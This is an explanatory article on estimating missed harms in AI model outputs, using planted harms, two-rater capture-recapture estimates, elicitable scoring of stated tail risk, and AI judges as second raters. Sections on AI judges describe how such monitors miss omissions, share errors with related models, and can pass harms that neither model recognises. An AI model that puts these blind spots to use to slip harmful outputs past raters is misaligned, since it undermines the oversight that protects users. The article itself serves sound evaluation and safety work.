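All of these designs fail if raters don't recognise harm. Testers can measure how much raters miss by planting harmful outputs among the ones to be rated, or by having two raters read the same outputs and comparing what each finds. If a developer states how bad a model's tail is, testers can also score that statement against later results.

### Planting harms with known answers

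Suppose testers hide 20 harmful answers among a model's real ones. A rater finds 14 of them, along with 7 harmful answers that the model really gave. The rater found 70% of the planted harms, so if the real ones are equally hard to spot, the 7 are also about 70% of the total:

$$\frac{7}{14/20} = 10$$

The rater therefore missed about three real harms. This estimate is rough, because a rater who finds 14 of 20 planted harms could have a true detection rate from about 46% to 88%, which puts the total number of real harms between 8 and 15. If the rater found 140 of 200 planted harms, the range would narrow to between 9 and 11. Both ranges ignore chance variation in how many of the real harms the rater noticed.

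*To Err Is Human* (2025) describes a test of an AI system that looks for mistakes in published AI papers. The system found 60% of 90 planted mistakes. In 60 randomly chosen papers, it reported 316 mistakes, and people confirmed 263 of them. If real mistakes were as easy to find as the planted ones, those papers would contain about 440 mistakes, or about seven per paper, compared with about four confirmed.

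The correction depends heavily on the rater catching real harms at the same rate as planted ones. Suppose the rater who found 70% of the planted harms would spot only 35% of real ones, because the testers planted obvious overdoses and the model's own errors are subtler. The true total would then be 20 instead of 10, and no one could tell from the results.

Airports have the same problem. Many use software that projects stored X-ray images of guns and bombs into passengers' bags, to keep security officers alert and check how many threats they find. For *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022), Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger asked 51 officers to rate 600 of these images from their own airport. About 34% had visible flaws or showed an unlikely scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. These faults affected 65% of images with a threat projected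 onto loose items in a tray, but only 8% of those with a threat inside a bag.

Officers at this airport found 88% of the projected threats and rated two thirds of the images as realistic. If they caught every threat that looked unrealistic, they caught only about 82% of the realistic ones, so they would miss about 18% of realistic threats instead of 12%. Riz à Porta and colleagues still think the system serves its purpose, since officers rated most of the images as realistic.

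Testers can make planted harms more realistic by editing real outputs. For *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, Ghafouri (2026) copied runs in which an AI agent had handled a patient's records correctly and put one error in each copy, such as a dose ten times too high. If the agent's final answer mentioned the dose, Ghafouri changed it there too. Ghafouri made only harmless edits to another 60 copies, such as reordering a list of fields, to check that judges were reacting to the errors and not to signs of editing.

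Omissions are harder to plant. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) tried 126 times to remove every trace of a fact from a clinical note. They had to discard 55 of the results, mostly because the fact still appeared somewhere else or the note no longer read naturally.

### Do planted harms make raters better?

Planting harms also makes harm more common in what raters read, which might counteract the low-prevalence effect. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) tested this with students who searched for rare letters among similar ones. In some blocks, the researchers added 50 extra displays, called probe trials, which usually contained a target. The students learned afterwards whether they had missed it. The results below cover only the ordinary displays.

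| Experiment | People | What the researchers tested | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 102 | Probes spread out, or a block of extra displays, half with targets | Both reduced misses by similar amounts |
| 2 | 160 | How often probes showed each of two targets | Larger gains for targets that appeared more often in probes, none for a target that never did |
| 3 | 32 | Where people looked | Misses fell from 32% to 24% |
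| 4 | 81 | Probes with and without feedback | Misses of the more frequently probed target fell from 30% to 21% |

Eye tracking in the third experiment suggested why the benefit was so specific. People looked first at shapes that resembled the target they had seen most often in the probes, but the probes didn't make them inspect more of each display. In the fourth experiment, probes could help without feedback, but only for the more frequently probed target.

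If this carries over to text, planting overdoses would help raters find overdoses but not answers that recommend a drug to a child who is allergic to it. A rater might find 80% of planted overdoses partly because the testers kept planting them, and someone who applied that 80% to allergy errors would underestimate how many the rater missed. For the same reason, testers can't measure a detection rate in one week and apply it to later weeks when they plant none.

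An earlier study, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016), compared planted targets with a second reading of each image. In Australian breast screening, two radiologists read each mammogram and a third settles disagreements. Chen and Howe simulated this with students, then tried having one student read each image. That halved the number of test images per student, and they used the time saved for "catch trials", extra images that always contained a target and came with feedback. The catch trials raised the share of images with a target from 4% to 44%, and the researchers told the students why targets were more common.

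In the first experiment, students looked for a faint letter T on a noisy background. Catch trials probably raised both the share of targets found (odds of about 9 to 1) and the false alarm rate (about 6 to 1). In the second, the targets were fuzzy ovals that looked more like tumours. Students again probably found more targets, but the false alarm rate almost tripled, to about 20%. Their ability to tell targets from everything else was about the same as with double reading. Chen and Howe advised against a clinical trial.

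With only seven pairs of first readers in each experiment, these results aren't precise. Catch trials may still be useful, since they roughly matched double reading for the same amount of work. The results probably differ from those of the probe experiments because the targets were harder to recognise. A letter T is unmistakable once someone looks at it, and the students in the probe experiments raised very few false alarms. An extra zero in a dose is similarly clear to a doctor. A slightly high dose for a child of unknown weight is more like a fuzzy oval, and in cases like that, planted harms might mainly make raters flag more safe answers.

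### Estimating the total from two raters

Testers can also estimate how many harms raters missed without planting any. Suppose two raters independently read the same outputs. The first finds 12 harmful ones, the second finds 10, and 6 are on both lists. The second rater found half of the first rater's 12, so they probably found about half of all the harms, and their 10 imply a total of 20. In general, if the raters find *n*₁ and *n*₂ harms and *m* are on both lists, the estimate is

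$$\frac{n_1 n_2}{m} = \frac{12 \times 10}{6} = 20$$

Ecologists count animals the same way, by catching some, marking and releasing them, then catching another sample. The raters found 16 different harms between them, so about four remain unfound. With numbers this small, the total could plausibly be from 16 to 25.

The formula breaks down if the lists have nothing in common, because it then divides by zero. A correction by Chapman avoids this:

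$$\frac{(n_1+1)(n_2+1)}{m+1} - 1$$

For the example above it gives 19.4. *Context Engineering* (2026) applies it to a case where one reviewer found no defects and the other found 12, which gives a total of 12. That total is little reassurance, because a reviewer who finds nothing provides no information about how many defects the other missed.

Both formulas assume that a harm one rater misses is no harder than average for the other to find. In practice, some harms are hard for everyone to find. Suppose a model has given 100 harmful answers, 50 obvious and 50 subtle, and each rater finds 90% of the obvious ones and 10% of the subtle ones. Each rater finds 50, and about 41 are on both lists. The estimated total is 50 × 50 / 41, or about 61. The raters found 59 different harmful answers between them, so the testers would conclude that about two remain, when there are really 41.

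*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) measured this kind of overlap between programs that detect AI-written text. Pangram 4 missed 36% of the texts that an open model from the same developer had missed, but only 4% of those the open model had caught. With these two detectors, the two-rater formula would give an estimated total that left out a third of the texts the open model missed. Misses also overlapped between less closely related detectors, but not as much.

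People also tend to miss the same things. Chen and Howe cite earlier experiments in which, when one searcher missed a target, the other often missed it too.

The estimate can also be too high. If one rater mostly checks doses and the other mostly checks for dangerous drug combinations, their lists will have little in common even if each is nearly complete for its own kind of harm. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) found that human and AI reviewers of research papers tend to notice different problems. It also found that different AI models together caught 83.3% of planted errors, compared with 71.6% for the best single model. A varied team is therefore better at finding harms, but its members' lists are a poor basis for estimating how many are left.

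Testers can check whether the two raters tend to miss the same harms by planting 20 known harms in the outputs they both review. If each rater misses 6 and their misses are unrelated, they should have about two misses in common (0.3 × 0.3 × 20 = 1.8). If they have five in common, the two-rater estimate is probably too low.

### Scoring a stated tail risk

A developer might state that the worst 1% of a model's outputs have an average harm score of 40, instead of reporting a count of harms. To check such statements, testers need a scoring rule that doesn't reward a developer for understating the risk. Statisticians call a quantity *elicitable* if some rule gives the best expected score only to someone who reports the true value. The mean is elicitable because reporting the true mean gives the lowest expected squared error.

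CVaR, the average over the worst share α of outcomes, is not elicitable. Suppose one robot has a cost of 50 in every episode, and another has a cost of 100 in 5% of episodes and 0 in the rest. Both have a CVaR of 50 at α = 10%. Now suppose a coin flip decides which robot runs each episode. Then 2.5% of episodes cost 100 and 50% cost 50, so the worst tenth averages

$$\frac{2.5 \times 100 + 7.5 \times 50}{10} = 62.5$$

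A scoring rule that made 50 the best report for each robot would also make 50 the best report for the mixture, because the mixture's expected score is the average of the two robots' expected scores. But the correct answer for the mixture is 62.5, so no scoring rule can make the correct answer the best report in all three cases. Tilmann Gneiting proved the general result in 2011. *What is the best risk measure in practice?* (2013) explains that his proof also relies on the fact that mixing two distributions with equal CVaR can change the CVaR.

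Tobias Fissler and Johanna Ziegel later showed that the problem is solved if the developer must also state the value at risk (VaR), the loss at the edge of the tail. Intuitively, VaR is elicitable by itself, and once it is known, CVaR is just an average of the losses beyond it. *Expected Shortfall is jointly elicitable with Value at Risk* (Fissler, Ziegel and Gneiting, 2015) describes how to use this result to check banks' risk estimates.

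One of the scoring rules in *Elicitability and backtesting* (2016) makes this easy to see. Let *v* be the stated VaR, *c* the stated CVaR and *C* the cost of an output. After some rearranging, the score is

$$\frac{1}{c}\left(v + \frac{\max(C-v,\,0)}{\alpha}\right) + \ln c$$

and lower is better. The average of the expression in brackets is the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula, which is lowest when *v* is the true VaR and then equals the true CVaR. The average score becomes CVaR/*c* + ln *c*, which is lowest when *c* is the true CVaR.

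The robot in the original CVaR example, with a cost of 100 in 10 of 100 episodes and 0 in the rest, has a CVaR of 100 at α = 10%. With *v* set to its VaR of 0, the average scores are:

| Stated CVaR | Average score |
|---|---|
| 50 | 5.91 |
| 100 | 5.61 |
| 200 | 5.80 |

The true value gets the best score, and stating half of it is worse than stating double.

The rule rewards a developer for predicting the harm that raters record, which may differ from the true harm. If raters mistakenly record three of the ten bad episodes as harmless, the best report becomes 70 instead of 100. Testers would therefore need to correct for missed harm before using the score to check a model's true tail risk.

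The score also needs a lot of data. Oestmann and Dickhaus (2026), in *On E-Backtesting*, simulated a related test for catching forecasters who understate CVaR. The simulated forecasters stated VaR correctly but understated how far the average of the tail lies beyond it. For the worst 1% of outcomes, if a forecaster stated only a fifth of the true distance, the test needed about 1,900 to 2,350 observations for an 80% chance of detecting the understatement, with the risk of a false accusation held to 5%. If the forecaster stated half the distance, 6,000 observations, the largest sample they tried, weren't enough for that.

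For the worst 0.1%, even 6,000 observations weren't enough to catch a forecaster who stated a fortieth of the distance. A sample that large contains only about six outcomes from the tail. Model B's lethal answers make up the worst 0.01% of its outputs. If catching the crudest understatement takes about 20 tail outcomes, as it did for the worst 1%, testers would need about 200,000 rated outputs from B, and far more to catch a moderate understatement.

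With little data, the result depends on who has the burden of proof. A test that passes every estimate not shown to be wrong will pass many bad ones. Fissler and colleagues suggest comparing a bank's estimates with those of a standard method, and discuss a stricter version in which the bank passes only if it shows that its own estimates are better. An AI developer could similarly have to show that its estimates are better than a simple default, such as the tail measured for the previous model. The developer would then fail if the sample were too small to show this.

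### AI judges as second raters

A second human rater doubles the cost of reading, so developers increasingly use a language model as the second rater. If the model reads each output separately, a long run of harmless outputs can't affect how it rates the next one, whereas a person might become less careful. But the model may still be bad at recognising severe harm.

Ghafouri tested six openly available models as judges of 416 agent runs with a planted error and 193 correct ones. Only 12 of the errors were in the highest severity class, which covers permanent harm and death, and nine of those were wrong doses. The results depended mostly on what the judges could see:

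| What the judge saw | Most severe errors missed | Correct runs wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Task and final answer | 11–21% | 54–56% |
| Also the agent's actions | 0% | 39–44% |
| Also the data from patient records | 3% | 7% |
| Also the agent's stated reasoning | 3–8% | 6–8% |

The ranges cover different instructions to the judges. Judges who saw only the final answer caught most of the severe errors, but only because they flagged more than half of all runs. They couldn't tell runs with an error from correct ones. Judges who also saw the patient data missed few severe errors and raised far fewer false alarms. Adding the agent's reasoning didn't improve the overall results, and it made judges worse at noticing when the agent misreported a value.

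The 3% miss rate represents about 2 misses in 72 verdicts (six judges on 12 errors), so the true rate could easily be several times higher. Fixed rules assigned the severity levels, and no clinician reviewed them. MedGemma, a model with extra medical training, was the only judge that missed potentially dangerous overdoses. It also did worse overall than the general-purpose model of the same size, so a developer can't assume that a medical model is the safest choice for checking medical answers.

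AI judges are much worse at noticing missing information than added or altered information. In the study by Fox and colleagues, judges scored clinical notes with and without a planted flaw. Eight judge designs ranked the flawed note lower 79% to 94% of the time when it contained added or altered information, but only 50% to 63% of the time when a fact was missing, where guessing would give 50%. Judges did better when they listed the facts from the consultation and then checked the note for each one. Even then, the better of two such methods caught only 37% of notes with an omission, and wrongly flagged 6% of complete ones.

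*Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (DeLucia, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for medical answers written for patients. AI judges were at best slightly better than chance at telling incomplete answers from complete ones. Doctors would still have had to read most of the dataset to catch 90% of the incomplete answers.

A judge can agree with people on most responses and still miss many of the harmful ones. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), a GPT-4o-mini judge agreed with people on 93% of 200 responses, half of which it had labelled safe and half unsafe. But 13 of the 14 disagreements were harmful responses that it had labelled safe, so 13% of the responses it passed were harmful. If this judge flagged 5% of a model's responses and 13% of the rest were also harmful, it would miss about 70% of all harmful responses, because it would pass many more responses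 than it flagged. The 13% would probably be lower for a safer model, but testers have to measure it by having people read some of the responses that the judge passed.

Other judges err in the opposite direction, by flagging safe responses as unsafe. The judge in *SARSteer* (2025) missed only 3 of 186 unsafe responses but wrongly flagged 43 of 314 safe ones. At that rate, it would raise about 1,400 false alarms for every lethal answer from model B. In *UDHRBench* (2026), which tests models on human rights, however, three of four AI judges missed violations more often than they wrongly flagged acceptable responses.

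### Do AI judges miss what people miss?

A second rater helps most when it misses different errors from the first. Fox and colleagues cite another study in which doctors caught planted omissions about as often as other errors, so a doctor could catch omissions that an AI judge misses. But *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) cites evidence that breast lesions that are hard for radiologists to diagnose are also hard for AI. It recommends that hospitals compare the errors of doctors and AI on the same cases, which current reporting standards apparently don't require.

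*CulturalRiddles* (2026) found something similar on a harmless task, marking answers to riddles. Where two AI judges disagreed about an answer, people disagreed 27% of the time, about eight times as often as where the judges agreed. Having people review the answers that AI judges disagree on would therefore find many of the difficult cases. But the two judges shared about two thirds of their errors, and reviewing only disagreements would miss those.

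Adding more AI judges may not help much if the judges share the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models tend to make the same mistakes, especially if they are accurate or come from the same developer. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors even between language models and a different type of AI judge. The risk of shared errors is greatest when a judge is closely related to the model it checks. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) warns that a GPT-based judge may give high scores to GPT-written medical text containing errors that neither model can recognise.

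None of these studies measured how often people and AI judges miss the same severe harms when such harms are as rare as model B's. In Ghafouri's tests, for example, most runs contained an error. Testers could measure this overlap by planting a few severe harms among thousands of ordinary outputs and having doctors and an AI judge read them all independently.

### Harms that nobody recognises

Suppose a widely used dosing chart contains an error, and a model recommends the dose on the chart. Two doctors who trust the chart will both call the answer safe, and so will an AI judge that learned from text based on it. The two-rater estimate will be the same however often the model gives this answer. Testers can't plant the error either, because they don't know it is an error. A developer who has to state the model's tail risk will get the best score by treating these answers as harmless, because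 the raters record them as harmless.

People could discover the error from evidence outside the ratings, such as hospital records of children who became ill after taking the dose the model recommended. But by then the advice has done harm, and someone still has to connect the illnesses to the model's answers.
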